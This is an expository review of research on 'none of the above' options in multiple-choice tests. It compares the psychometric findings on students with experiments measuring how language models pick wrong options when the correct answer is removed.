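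If the objection were right and the screening mainly suited ChatGPT, Gemini and their relatives, other companies' models should have gained less from it. The forced-choice rates of the seven OpenAI and Google models fell by between 3.2 and 6.1 points, while Claude Sonnet 5's fell by 5.6 and that of Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, fell by 7.0. This is only mild evidence against the objection, because models trained on similar text may treat the same wording as clear.

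*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) describes a bank of exam questions for judges, filtered to remove every item that one model could answer without seeing the question. With the question hidden, that model scored 20.4% on the remaining 8,128 items, which is below chance, while GPT-5.6, which had played no part in the selection, scored 51.5%. The filter targeted guessable items rather than ambiguous ones, but a model's judgement that an item is ambiguous could be just as specific to that model.

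Having people review the questions that a model flags can rescue good items, but it won't find faulty ones that the model passed. Finding those requires checking a random sample of the accepted questions too, preferably with two people working separately so that their agreement can be measured. For mathematics, a program can often do better than a person or a model by calculating the answer and comparing it with the value of every option. It would detect that 15/60 equals 1/4, but it would not check whether the question was clear.

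## What "none of the above" does to tests taken by people

Researchers have measured how "none of the above" (NOTA) affects students' scores since at least the 1940s. In a typical experiment, different groups answer the ordinary, NOTA-key and NOTA-distractor versions of the same questions. Students usually do worse when NOTA is the key. Researchers agree less about its effect as a distractor, and about whether it makes an item better or worse at separating strong students from weak ones.

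### How much harder the questions become

When DiBattista, Sinnige-Egger and Fortuna (2014) made "none of the above" the correct answer, the average score fell from 0.614 to 0.418. Klapproth (2025), in *Welche Rolle spielen Distraktoren in Multiple-Choice-Aufgaben für die Testqualität?*, credits them with the usual explanation that this turns a recognition task into a recall task. For example, if a question asks for the symbol for potassium and K is not listed, a student who would have recognised it must either recall it or rule out P, Pt and Po. Students who can do neither tend to choose the option that looks closest to right.

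*A Systematic Assessment of ‘None of the Above’ on Multiple Choice Tests* (Pachai, DiBattista and Kim, 2015) tested NOTA as both the key and a distractor in real psychology exams. *Evaluating the use of ‘none of the above’ in multiple choice testing*, an earlier talk by Pachai, describes the design. Each exam had five versions and contained five experimental questions. Across the versions, each question appeared once in its ordinary form, once with NOTA as the key, and three times with NOTA replacing a different distractor. Every student saw all five arrangements, each on a different question, and about 3,000 students a year took the course. NOTA made questions harder when it was the key, but replacing a distractor with it did not change difficulty, however good or bad the distractor had been.

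Little (2023), in *Does Using None-of-the-Above (NOTA) Hurt Students' Confidence?*, also found little or no harm from NOTA as a distractor. In four experiments, students correctly answered 53%, 64%, 68% and 66% of questions with NOTA as a distractor, compared with 56%, 68%, 68% and 66% of ordinary ones. Their confidence in each answer, recorded as they went along, hardly differed either. But when they rated each type of question as a whole, they were less confident about the NOTA questions in all four experiments.

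Three other experiments suggest the opposite. Jonsdottir, Jonmundsson and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of the Number of Distractors*, analysed online statistics drills by 271 students in Iceland. On questions with four options, they estimated the chance of a correct response at 0.89 without "none of the above", 0.86 when it was the right answer and 0.82 when it was a wrong option.

Klapproth gave 128 students one of three 30-question tests of political knowledge. The average score was 75% on the ordinary test, 49% on the one where "none of the above" (NOTA) was usually the correct answer, and 44% on the one where it was usually a wrong answer. Each NOTA version had 20 questions of one kind and 10 of the other to stop students spotting a pattern, which makes the comparison between the two less clear. The five-point gap between them wasn't statistically significant. The drop from 75% is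 much larger than the other drops found when NOTA was a wrong answer. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the groups differed enough to explain the drop, but the three versions shared no unaltered questions that could have confirmed that the groups were similar. Students also took the test unsupervised, on their own devices.

An experiment in Madrid, published in 2026, did include such a check. Psychology students took one of three forms of a 30-question statistics test with three options per question, and the final analysis included 409 of them. Ten questions were the same on every form, and the groups did about equally well on them. The other 20 were ordinary on one form. On each of the other two forms, NOTA was the correct answer in ten of the 20 and a distractor in the other ten, with the roles swapped between forms.

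The researchers estimated the effect of NOTA on the chance of success, on a standardised scale, at −0.24 as the key (95% interval −0.40 to −0.08) and −0.44 as a distractor (−0.58 to −0.29). In a second model, NOTA added 0.20 to a question's difficulty as the key and 0.31 as a distractor, which would lower a student's even chance of success to about 45% and 42% respectively. Both effects are small. The intervals for the two roles overlap in both models, so the evidence that NOTA makes questions harder is stronger than the evidence that its effect is larger as a distractor.

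The researchers had expected "none of the above" to do more harm as the correct answer than as a wrong option. They found the opposite, and suggest that this happened because their test was harder than the earlier ones.

Not every experiment found that NOTA makes questions harder. In one, 142 high-school students took an English reading test without NOTA and, two weeks later, a parallel test with it. They found the NOTA questions easier. But the NOTA test always came second, so practice could explain the improvement.

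### Who chooses it

Difficulty records only how many students went wrong. Distractor analysis looks at which wrong option they chose and how good those students were. Pachai's talk gives an example, which shows how many students at each grade chose each option:

| Option | Grade A students | Grade B students | Grade C students | Grade D students | Grade F students |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 5% | 5% | 23% | 32% |
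| B | 0% | 2% | 1% | 5% | 7% |
| C (key) | 90% | 83% | 66% | 35% | 37% |
| D | 10% | 11% | 27% | 37% | 24% |

Option A works well as a distractor because it attracts weak students and almost no strong ones. Option D also works well, though it appeals most to students just above the bottom. Option B barely works as a distractor. By a common rule, a distractor is non-functional if fewer than 5% of test-takers choose it. A question's distractor efficiency is the share of its distractors that at least 5% choose.

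Distractor efficiency doubled in Klapproth's experiment, from 0.45 without NOTA to 0.90 in both NOTA versions. This is less impressive than it sounds, because with 40 to 45 students per version, a distractor counted as functional if only two or three people chose it. Efficiency also tends to rise whenever a test gets harder, because there are more wrong answers to spread among the distractors.

As a distractor, NOTA drew 33.6% of answers, more than half of the wrong ones and nearly as many as the right option (37.5%). These figures don't match the 44% average score for the same version, possibly because they cover only the 20 questions in which NOTA was a distractor. By contrast, more than 12,000 students at two American universities tended to avoid the distractors "none of the above" and "zero" on a standard physics test.

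The kind of question probably matters. Someone who has worked out a number can compare it with the options, and NOTA is the obvious choice if it isn't there. Researchers found this pattern when they read the written working of 169 university students on NOTA questions. Among students who went wrong, those with better working were more likely to choose NOTA. *A novel examination of none-of-the-above*, a 2023 dissertation, looked for a general tendency to choose NOTA, and its abstract reports mixed results.

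DiBattista and Kurzawa analysed 1,198 classroom test questions and found that a question separated stronger from weaker students much less well when one of its distractors (wrong options) attracted the stronger students. Distractors that fewer than 5% of students chose had little effect on this discrimination.

Those results help show whether NOTA is better than a distractor that nobody chooses. Pachai and colleagues ranked the distractors they replaced by how well each one separated strong students from weak. Discrimination fell when NOTA replaced the best distractors and didn't change when it replaced the worst. A teacher who has run out of plausible wrong answers therefore loses little by using NOTA, but may not gain much either. The talk had reported no significant effect on discrimination, but it grouped distractors by how often students chose them, which is a different measure of quality.

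### Crossing out options and guessing

The simplest model of a multiple-choice test assumes that students either know the answer or guess blindly. Jonsdottir and colleagues used it to estimate that 17.3% of their students were guessing, based on questions with between one and seven distractors. If everyone else had known the answer, going from three distractors to seven would have lowered the success rate by two percentage points, from 87% to 85%. Their estimates of the success rate fell by six points, from 89% to 83%. Extra distractors may lead students with only partial knowledge to answer incorrectly.

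The Nedelsky model allows for such partial knowledge. It is named after Leo Nedelsky, who used the idea in a 1954 method for setting standards on tests. *The Nedelsky Model For Multiple Choice Items* (Bechger, Maris and colleagues, 2003) describes a test-taker who first crosses out every option they recognise as wrong, then guesses at random among the rest. In the model, more able people recognise more wrong options, and nobody crosses out the right one.

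Suppose that a question has three distractors and that a test-taker has the same chance, s, of recognising each as wrong. They may cross out all three, two, one or none, which leaves them choosing among one, two, three or four options. Their chance of success is

$$E = s^3 + \frac{3s^2(1-s)}{2} + \frac{3s(1-s)^2}{3} + \frac{(1-s)^3}{4} = \frac{1+s+s^2+s^3}{4}$$

For someone who recognises each wrong option 80% of the time, E is 0.738. For someone who manages only 20%, it is 0.312.

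If NOTA replaces the key, the three distractors stay the same and NOTA, being correct, is never crossed out, so the chance of success is still E. Elimination alone therefore cannot explain why NOTA-keyed questions are harder. The obvious candidate is recognition. Many students who see K know at once that it is right, without considering P, Pt or Po.

Let r be the chance of recognising the right answer on sight. On an ordinary question, a test-taker succeeds by recognising the answer or, failing that, by elimination and guessing:

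$$P_{\text{ordinary}} = r + (1-r)E$$

When NOTA is the key, there is no right answer to recognise, so the chance is just E. (A student who can recall the answer unaided will cross out all the options, and s covers that.)

When NOTA is a distractor, recognition works again. But anyone who doesn't recognise the answer has no way to cross out NOTA, because the only proof that NOTA is wrong is that one of the other options is right. NOTA then competes with the key and with whichever of the two remaining distractors survive:

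$$P_{\text{distractor}} = r + (1-r)\left[\frac{s^2}{2} + \frac{2s(1-s)}{3} + \frac{(1-s)^2}{4}\right]$$

The table gives the results for two invented students. The weaker one has s = 0.2 and r = 0.1, and the stronger one has s = 0.8 and r = 0.7.

| Version | Weaker student | Stronger student | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 38% | 92% | 54 points |
| NOTA as key | 31% | 74% | 43 points |
| NOTA as distractor | 36% | 83% | 47 points |

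For the stronger student facing NOTA as a distractor, the bracket is 0.437, so the chance of answering correctly is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.437 = 0.83. Both NOTA versions are harder than the ordinary one, and NOTA as the key is the hardest. Persson's (2023) *Multiple-choice test items with "none of the above" as an alternative*, a mathematical analysis of idealised tests, also finds that both NOTA versions are harder, though guessing offsets part of the increase in difficulty when NOTA is the key.

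The model does not account for students' liking or dislike of NOTA. A student who refuses to choose it while any listed option still looks possible will do worse than the figures in the table when NOTA is the key, and better when it is a distractor. Such reluctance would help explain why Pachai and colleagues found no added difficulty when NOTA was a distractor.

### Why the distractor can do more harm than the key

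A change in r alone can reverse the order in the table. If the stronger student recognised the right answer on sight only 40% of the time, their success rate would be 84% on the ordinary version, 74% with NOTA as the key and 66% with NOTA as a distractor. For this student, the order switches when r is about 0.53. Below that, the loss from being unable to rule out NOTA exceeds the loss from not seeing the right answer.

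This gives the Madrid researchers' explanation a possible mechanism. Their test concerned common misconceptions in statistics, and a student may well see what is wrong with one statement without being sure that another is right. But a hard question can lower s as well as r, and then the order need not change. Difficulty also can't be the full explanation, because the Icelandic questions were easy, with 89% success in the ordinary version, and NOTA still did more harm as a distractor.

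Another possible reason is how the Madrid researchers built their questions. When they added NOTA as a distractor, they removed the distractor that had performed worse in earlier data, but when they made NOTA the key, they kept both distractors. For a student who recognises the right answer half the time, rules out the better distractor half the time and always rules out the weak one, the model gives scores on three-option questions of 88% for the ordinary version, 75% with NOTA as the key and 71% with NOTA as a distractor. If both distractors were as good as the better one, the scores would be 79%, 58% and 71%, and NOTA would again lower scores more as the key.

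So the choice of distractor to replace could have produced the reversal by itself. A weak distractor is easy to rule out, so replacing it with an option that is hard to rule out makes the question harder. The researchers acknowledge that replacing other distractors might have given different results. Pachai and colleagues avoided this problem by replacing each distractor in turn.

The Madrid team also concluded that NOTA makes a test less fair because it affects some students more than others. Their evidence was that the estimated spread in this effect across students was reliably above zero. This is weak support, because a spread can't be negative and their method would nearly always estimate it as above zero. Personality scores didn't explain the differences.

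### Why findings on discrimination conflict

Results on discrimination are less consistent than those on difficulty. According to Klapproth's review, Wesman and Bennett (1946) found that NOTA questions discriminate less well, Rich and Johanson (1990) found that they discriminate better, and Crehan and Haladyna (1991) found no difference. In *Evaluation of five guidelines for option development in multiple-choice item-writing*, Martínez, Moreno and colleagues (2009) analysed 630 questions from 21 university exams taken by 5,013 people and found that NOTA slightly reduced discrimination when it was the correct answer.

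Persson offers an explanation for the conflicting findings that doesn't require any of them to be wrong. In a test that mixes formats, ordinary questions discriminate better than NOTA questions unless the ordinary ones are in the minority. Two researchers could therefore use the same questions and reach opposite conclusions because one put more NOTA questions in the test.

The reason is easiest to see with item-total correlation, which measures how closely success on one question tracks the score on the whole test. If most questions share one format, the total mostly reflects what that format measures, including any skill or habit specific to it. Questions in the other format then correlate less strongly with the total.

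An invented test with 15 ordinary and 5 NOTA questions shows the effect. Suppose that success on any two ordinary questions correlates at 0.20, on any two NOTA questions at 0.16, and on one of each at 0.12. An ordinary question's correlations with every question in the test, including itself, add up to 1 + 14 × 0.20 + 5 × 0.12 = 4.40. For a NOTA question, the sum is 1 + 4 × 0.16 + 15 × 0.12 = 3.44. If all questions have the same variance, a question's item-total correlation is its sum divided by 9.12, the standard deviation of the total score in units of one question's standard deviation.

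| Questions in the test | Ordinary questions | NOTA questions |
|---|---|---|
| 15 ordinary, 5 NOTA | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| 10 ordinary, 10 NOTA | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| 5 ordinary, 15 NOTA | 0.41 | 0.44 |

The questions are equally good in every row, and only the numbers of each kind change. Yet NOTA questions look clearly worse in the first row and slightly better in the last.

This makes a simple average of past results hard to interpret. Knowles and Welch (1992), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Item Discrimination and Difficulty in Multiple-Choice Items*, reviewed the experiments on both statistics. The average effect on discrimination across many tests can be near zero either because NOTA makes no difference or because the tests had different mixes of questions. To tell which, a reviewer needs to know how many NOTA questions each test contained.

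Klapproth's experiment avoided most of the problem by comparing a test with no "none of the above" (NOTA) questions to two tests in which every question had NOTA as an option. Both NOTA tests, however, mixed questions where NOTA was the key with questions where it was a distractor. Average discrimination was 0.45 without NOTA, 0.40 when NOTA was mostly a distractor and 0.38 when it was mostly the key. Reliability fell from 0.90 to 0.88 and 0.87, respectively. All the differences point towards slightly worse measurement, but none was significant. Klapproth had 128 students instead of the planned 153, and comparing correlations usually takes far larger samples, so the results don't rule out a small loss of quality.

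### Being right without knowing the answer

Gross (1994), quoted in Pachai's talk, objected that NOTA as the correct answer "rewards examinees with serious knowledge deficiencies or misinformation". Rewarding knowledge deficiencies and rewarding misinformation are different problems, and the elimination model helps show how serious each is.

A student with gaps in their knowledge may cross out an option or two and then guess. The weaker student in the model correctly answers 31% of questions where NOTA is the key, but crosses out all three distractors on only 0.8% of them. About 97% of this student's correct answers on these questions therefore involve luck, compared with about 72% on ordinary questions, where the student sometimes recognises the right answer. For the stronger student, 31% of correct answers involve luck when NOTA is the key, compared with 7% on ordinary questions. The exact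 percentages depend on the invented values of s and r, but as long as r is above zero, a correct choice of NOTA is weaker evidence of knowledge than a correct choice of K.

Misinformation has a more extreme effect. The student who believes that potassium's symbol is Pm always succeeds when NOTA is the key and always fails when it is a distractor. If NOTA is the key in a quarter of the questions that offer it, someone misinformed about all of them will score 25%, the same as a blind guesser on a test with four options. If it is the key in half, they will score 50%. Using NOTA as both the key and a distractor therefore limits the damage to the total score, provided it isn't the key too often, but each mark gained this way is still undeserved.

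Making "none of the above" (NOTA) the correct answer to half the questions can also change how people behave. Little notes that two earlier experiments did this, that teachers would rarely do so, and that it may be why participants in those experiments avoided choosing NOTA.

Pachai suggested a more direct remedy, asking students who choose NOTA to write down the right answer for a bonus. This would expose the student who writes "Pm", but it is less convenient than ordinary multiple choice because somebody has to mark the written answers.

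The best-known defence of "none of the above" (NOTA) is García-Pérez's *In defence of 'none of the above'* (1993). Jonsdottir and colleagues summarise it as arguing that questions with this option can be preferable to conventional ones for estimating ability accurately. Klapproth cites the same article for the idea that teachers use NOTA to make a test harder and so measure ability better.

Questions with NOTA as the key can separate two good students better than ordinary questions, which are too easy for them, because NOTA still requires them to examine every option. The gap in the table is widest on the ordinary version because those two students are far apart in ability. Suppose a third student recognises wrong options and right answers 95% of the time. On ordinary questions, this student scores almost 100% and the stronger of the original two scores 92%, a gap of about 7 points. When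 NOTA is the key, they score 93% and 74%, a gap of 19 points.

In the model, NOTA makes it harder to tell a weak student from a strong one, who differ greatly in how often they recognise the right answer, but easier to tell two strong students apart. The slight loss of discrimination that Martínez and colleagues found in university exams fits this if the classes contained a wide range of ability. To test García-Pérez's claim properly, a researcher would have to compare the two formats separately at different levels of ability, in groups large enough to detect a modest difference.

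## How language models respond when the right option is removed

Language models, like students, do worse when "none of the above" (NOTA) is the right answer, and the scores of models studied up to 2025 mostly fell more than students' scores do. Students' average score fell by about 20 percentage points in DiBattista and colleagues' experiment, while the average for 28 models fell by 39 points in a similar experiment. Several newer models reject about 80% to 90% of mathematics questions with no right option, but they sometimes pick a wrong option straight after working out the right answer.

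### Results on older models

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues replaced option D in MMLU with "none of the above" (NOTA) and tested four models with between 800 million and 52 billion parameters. NOTA was the right answer wherever D had been the key, and accuracy fell sharply. The largest model chose NOTA much too rarely, and 20 solved examples in the prompt worked no better than five. Yet when that model was asked whether a single proposed answer was true, its probabilities were roughly right. It was apparently better at judging single options than at rejecting a whole list.

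That experiment mixed questions where "none of the above" (NOTA) was the correct answer with questions where it was incorrect. Tam and colleagues separated the two. The 28 models they tested wrote out their reasoning before answering.

| Model | Ordinary version | NOTA as key | NOTA as distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90.8% | 65.7% | 85.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 89.9% | 60.3% | 80.8% |
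| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 93.4% | 59.2% | 86.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 89.2% | 48.7% | 82.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 88.0% | 38.4% | 82.1% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 80.2% | 20.6% | 76.0% |
| *Average of 28 models* | 73.8% | 35.0% | 67.4% |

Tam and colleagues describe a consistent drop of 30–50%, but in their results DeepSeek-V3 lost 28% of its original score and Claude 3 Haiku lost 74%.

Claude 3 Haiku's 20.6% is lower than the 25% expected from blind guessing, and five other models also scored below 25%. The elimination model of how students answer can't produce such a score, because even a student who rules out no options has a one-in-four chance. Something must have made these models choose NOTA less often than chance, such as a reluctance to pick it or a mistaken belief in one of the distractors. Two of the six scored only 25% and 27% on the ordinary version, which suggests that many of their replies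 were cut short or unreadable, and this may explain their low scores instead.

Elhady and colleagues mainly wanted to make existing benchmarks harder, so their WiCkeD procedure mixes the two roles again. It leaves best-answer items alone and, in every other question, deletes a random option and adds NOTA at the end of the list. The researchers made five random versions of each of six benchmarks and gave them to 18 open-weight models, with five solved examples in each prompt. Average accuracy fell from 70.8% to 58.5%. A drop of 12 points looks mild beside 39, but the two results agree quite well. On a four-option question, the procedure deletes the key a quarter of the time. Suppose that accuracy falls by 38.8 points on those questions and by 6.4 points on the rest, as it did for Tam and colleagues. WiCkeD alters about 89% of the questions in an average benchmark, so the expected drop is

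$$0.89\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\times 38.8+\tfrac{3}{4}\times 6.4\right)\approx 12.9 \text{ points}$$

The match is partly luck, since the models and prompts differed and some of the benchmarks have more than four options. Still, a modest overall drop on WiCkeD is compatible with a very large drop on the questions where the right option was removed.

The procedure also changed the ranking of models. Qwen2.5-7B trailed the much larger Llama 3.1 70B by 2 points on the original benchmarks and by 12 on WiCkeD.

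Elhady and colleagues also let the smaller models reason in writing on the three MMLU benchmarks, and the average drop changed little, from 5.6 points to 5.2. The drop shrank from 5.0 points to 3.3 for the six instruction-tuned models (those trained to follow requests), but grew from 6.7 to 8.2 for the six matching base models, which had only learned to continue text.

*None of the Others* replaced the correct option in every question with "None of the other answers" and did not ask for written reasoning. On MMLU in English, 16 models lost an average of 57% of their original accuracy. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 86% to 40%. Two models trained to reason at length before answering lost less, with o3-mini falling from 89% to 65% and DeepSeek-R1-70B from 72% to 60%. But percentage losses make weak models look better than they are. Llama 2 7B had the third-smallest loss because it started at 40%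 and fell to 29%, which is close to chance.

The same contrast appeared in medicine, where Bedi and colleagues used 68 questions and asked every model to reason in writing. When the right option was removed, DeepSeek-R1 went from 63 correct answers to 57 and o3-mini from 65 to 54. The four models not trained for reasoning each lost between 18 and 26 correct answers, with Llama 3.3 70B falling from 55 to 29.

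Bedi and colleagues argue that a model which truly reasoned would score the same on both versions, because the clinical reasoning hasn't changed. This standard is too strict, because a doctor who reaches the right diagnosis with some doubt gains confidence from seeing it on the list, and removing it takes away that confirmation. The standard would also imply that the students whose scores fell on NOTA questions weren't reasoning.

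### Results on newer models

The fullest recent results come from Kim and Jung, who reported on nine models in October 2026. They removed the correct option from the 1,118 mathematics questions that had passed their filter, leaving nine of the ten options and no "none of the above". They asked each model for reasoning, told it to abstain if no choice was correct, and said it would score 4 points for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Each model took both versions of the test three times, and the percentages below are averages over those runs.

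| Model | Accuracy, key present | Abstained, key removed | Forced choice, key removed | Forced choice on reliably solved questions | Number of reliably solved questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 96.2% | 90.1% | 9.9% | 9.1% | 1,025 |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.4% | 89.0% | 11.0% | 8.6% | 847 |
| GPT-5 | 98.3% | 88.4% | 11.6% | 10.2% | 1,080 |
| GPT-5-mini | 97.5% | 85.6% | 14.4% | 12.8% | 1,068 |
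| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 96.5% | 83.8% | 16.2% | 13.6% | 1,046 |
| GPT-5-nano | 94.1% | 81.1% | 18.9% | 15.5% | 1,004 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.7% | 79.3% | 20.7% | 19.4% | 1,051 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 95.3% | 69.0% | 31.0% | 27.6% | 1,032 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 78.1% | 47.8% | 52.2% | 45.5% | 726 |

A model's accuracy on ordinary questions is a poor predictor of its forced-choice rate, which is how often it picks a wrong option when the correct one is missing. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.0 Flash were almost equally accurate, but Claude's forced-choice rate was twice as high.

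These were not the strongest models of late 2026, and the settings may have limited some of them. The GPT-5 and Gemini models ran at low reasoning effort and Claude Sonnet 5 at medium. More effort might well reduce forced choices, but these runs don't show by how much.

The gap between GPT-5's 88% and the roughly 60% scored by the best models in 2025 also isn't a measure of progress, because the older tests covered many subjects, while this one had only mathematics and an explicit instruction to abstain. When Kim and Jung gave GPT-5-mini 340 MMLU questions from mixed subjects, it answered 94.0% correctly with the correct option present but made a forced choice on 46.5% with that option removed. Qwen3-8B's forced-choice rate in the same test was 40.3%.

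Other results from 2026 vary just as widely. In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, the instructions allowed "none" as a reply to questions whose answer was missing. Across eleven models, the share of these questions that a model answered anyway ranged from 12% to 97.5%. A stricter measure gave credit only when a model matched every answer that was present and declined every one that was missing. Gemini 3.8 Flash did this 30% of the time, and five of the eleven models never did.

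*When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) reports an experiment that removed every correct choice from a list and added "none of the above". When the remaining choices came at random from elsewhere in the dataset, the models selected "none of the above" on 93% to 100% of lists. They selected it less often when the remaining choices were the question's own distractors. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several articles, they did so on 79% to 88% of lists. On lists drawn from European Court of Human Rights cases, they did so on only 7% to 37%. GPT-6 Luna Decisions, one of the newest models in any of these experiments, scored 79% on the HotpotQA lists and 17% on the court ones. Some of the court failures may be defensible answers, since lawyers can disagree about which choices are wrong.

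Models that process video seem to be worse at recognising when no option is correct. *When No Answer Is Correct* (2026) tested six of them, and one, Qwen3-VL-8B, detected a missing answer between 18% and 30% of the time, depending on where "none of the above" appeared in the list.

### Counting only the questions a model can solve

A forced choice can mean that a model failed to notice a missing answer or that it never knew the answer. Kim and Jung try to separate these with what they call correct-conditioned analysis. They first find the questions that a model answers correctly in all three runs with the key present. Then they remove the key and measure the forced-choice rate on those questions only:

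$$\text{conditional forced-choice rate} = \frac{F}{N}$$

N is the number of usable replies to the reliably solved questions after the correct option is removed, and F is the number of those replies that pick a listed option. The last two columns of the table give the rate F/N and the number of questions it is based on.

GPT-5 made a forced choice on 10.2% of the 1,080 questions it could reliably solve, or about 110 per run. It made about 130 forced choices on the whole test, so roughly 85% of its failures were on questions it could reliably solve. On the other 38 questions, it made a forced choice about half the time. For GPT-4.1-nano, the same calculation gives only 57%. Not knowing the answer could therefore explain many of the weaker model's failures, but few of GPT-5's.

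Requiring three correct runs also removes most lucky guesses if the runs are independent, since a model guessing at random among ten options would be right all three times once in a thousand tries. But the two GPT-4.1 models ran at temperature zero, which makes a model repeat its answers, so one lucky guess could easily count three times.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) had earlier used a stricter filter in *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (MCQA is multiple-choice question answering). They kept only the questions that a model answered correctly in every possible order of the options, and they chose subjects that test knowledge rather than calculation. When they replaced the correct option with "none of the above" (NOTA), GPT-4o chose it on 60% of the MMLU questions it had passed, and Llama 3 8B on 18%. With worked examples in which NOTA was the right answer,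 the rates were 69% for GPT-4o and 19% for Llama 3 8B.

Neither filter shows that a model could have produced the answer unaided. *From Small to Large* (2026) tested twelve models on 2,576 medical questions, and their average accuracy was 82.3% with the options and 50.9% without them. Part of this gap may come from questions that make little sense without a list. But a model can reliably pick the right answer from a list without being able to name it. Such a model passes either filter and then fails when the right option is removed, for the same reason as a student who can recognise K but not recall it. A better filter would keep only the questions that a model answers correctly before it sees any options.

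Conditioning also makes models harder to compare, because each model is scored on a different set of questions. Suppose a test has 60 easy questions and 40 hard ones, and that two models, with the key removed, both make a forced choice on 5% of the easy questions and 30% of the hard ones. The weaker model reliably solves only the easy questions, so its conditional rate is 5%. The stronger model reliably solves all 100, so its rate is (3 + 12)/100, or 15%, and it looks three times worse only because its rate includes the hard questions.

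This could explain why Qwen3-8B, a small model, has the lowest conditional rate in the table. Its 8.6% was measured on 847 questions, while GPT-5's 10.2% was measured on 1,080. Comparing the two models on the questions they both reliably solve would be fairer, but this shared set shrinks and becomes easier as more models are added.

Missing replies are an even bigger problem for Qwen3-8B. Kim and Jung excluded replies that were incomplete or gave no readable answer. This made little difference for most models, but only 76.9% of Qwen3-8B's replies were usable when the key was removed. It failed to finish 5.6% of its replies with the key present and 21.4% without it, perhaps because it kept searching for a correct option until it reached its output limit.

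Its 11.0% forced-choice rate is therefore a share of the usable replies. Of all 1,118 questions, 8.5% got a forced choice and 23.1% got no usable reply. If all the missing replies would have been abstentions, the true rate is 8.5%, the lowest of the nine models. If all of them would have been forced choices, the rate is 31.6%, about the same as GPT-4.1-mini's. An evaluator who wants to rank models should report both limits, or count an unfinished reply as a failure to reject and say so.

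### Why models pick a wrong option

Wang and colleagues think that a model picks the least wrong option without checking whether it is right. If so, a model will pick the next best option when the right one is removed. They tested this by turning each option into a true-or-false question, using only questions that the model had answered correctly in every order of the options. Llama 3 70B accepted 97% of the right answers but rejected only 42% of the wrong ones. GPT-4o accepted 95% and rejected 73%.

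A model that tends to say yes would produce the same pattern, so this is weaker support than it looks. Another of their tests has a similar weakness. They asked models to select every correct option on questions the models had previously got wrong, and the selections usually included both the right answer and the earlier mistake. A model that selected all four options would do that too. The evidence would be more convincing if the wrong option a model accepts as true were also the one it picks when the right answer is removed.

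The contrast between random choices and a question's own distractors supports the idea better. The models nearly always reject a list of random choices, but they often pick a distractor that is close to right. The video experiment also supports the idea. Removing the right answer barely lowered the models' confidence in the option they picked, and NOTA mostly received a probability near zero. The models seem to have ranked the ordinary options against one another without comparing them with NOTA.

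*None of the Others* attributes the drop in accuracy to memorisation instead. A model that has seen a question in training, or has learned to associate its wording with the answer, can't rely on that memory or association once the answer is removed. Models lost more accuracy on MMLU, which is public (57%), than on a Spanish university-entrance exam that had never been published (50%). This is some evidence for the explanation, but the exams also differ in many other ways, including how many options their questions have.

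Translation gives a cleaner comparison because the questions stay the same. On both exams, models' scores fell slightly more in translation than in the original language, by 58.4% compared with 56.9% on MMLU and 50.2% compared with 49.8% on the private exam. If the models relied on remembered text, their scores should have fallen more in the original language. The abstract of *None of the Others* states the opposite, apparently because the scores themselves, rather than the losses, were higher in the original language. Students, who haven't memorised the test, also lose marks when "none of the above" is the correct answer. Memorised questions may add a little to the drop, but a 50% loss on an unpublished exam needs another explanation.

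Tam and colleagues suggest that the subject matters because in mathematics a model calculates an answer and then looks for it on the list, so it detects when the answer is missing, whereas in business ethics it has to weigh the options against each other. They found much smaller drops in mathematics, though they report the business ethics drop as 48.1% in one place and 66.3% in another. GPT-5-mini's much higher forced-choice rate on mixed subjects also fits this explanation. But subjects like business ethics also have more questions where a second option is defensible, and a filter won't catch all of them.

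Changing how a model answers while keeping the subject fixed gives better evidence. Kim and Jung also ran their mathematics test with an instruction to answer immediately, without explanation. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's forced-choice rate on the questions it reliably solved rose from 13.6% to 69.5%. GPT-5-mini's barely changed, from 12.8% to 13.4%, presumably because it reasons before replying regardless of the prompt. So a model that picks the right option without working it out often fails to recognise when that option is missing.

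Even when models reason, they may be comparing options. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) found that models scored well above chance when they were given only the options. When they were given the question too, their written reasoning often used the same strategies.

Some failures happen even after a correct calculation. Kim and Jung give two examples from GPT-5-mini. In one, the model correctly calculated the sum of an infinite series as 1.58198. The keyed answer, 1.581, had been removed, so the model chose 1.618 as the closest option. It had some reason to do this. The sum rounds to 1.582, so test-takers already had to choose the nearest number in the original question.

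The other question is how many points a network needs to guarantee that it contains either three points all joined to each other or two points that aren't joined. GPT-5-mini correctly derived the answer, 3, and identified that it was missing from the choices. It then treated the question as containing a mistake and, referring to a better-known problem whose answer is 6, concluded that "the intended answer must be 6".

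Assuming that an exam question has an answer is usually sensible. Let q be the share of questions with no right option, and let e be the chance that a test-taker's own answer to a sound question is wrong and not on the list. If a test-taker can't find their answer, the probability that the question really has no right option is

$$\frac{q}{q+(1-q)e}$$

This assumes that nobody's answer to an invalid question happens to be listed. If 1% of questions are invalid and e is 5%, the probability that an unlisted answer reflects an invalid question is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.0495), or about 17%, so the test-taker should suspect their own arithmetic. If half the questions are invalid, the probability is 95%. A warning that changes what the test-taker expects could therefore change the right response, even if their knowledge stays the same. In Kim and Jung's experiment, an explicit statement that there might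 be no correct choice cut Gemini 3.0 Flash's forced choices on reliably solved questions from 31.2% to 9.1%. The remaining 9.1% needs some other explanation, unless the model disregarded the statement.

These explanations can all be partly true. GPT-5-mini calculated the sum of the series and still chose the least wrong option. Each explanation predicts that a different change should shrink the drop, so testing those changes could show how much each one contributes.

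| Explanation | Change that should help most |
|---|---|
| The model picks the least wrong option | Replace close distractors with irrelevant ones |
| The model remembers the original answer | Use questions written after its training ended |
| The model compares options instead of working out an answer | Make it commit to an answer before it sees the options |
| The model assumes that every question has an answer | Warn it that some questions have no right option |

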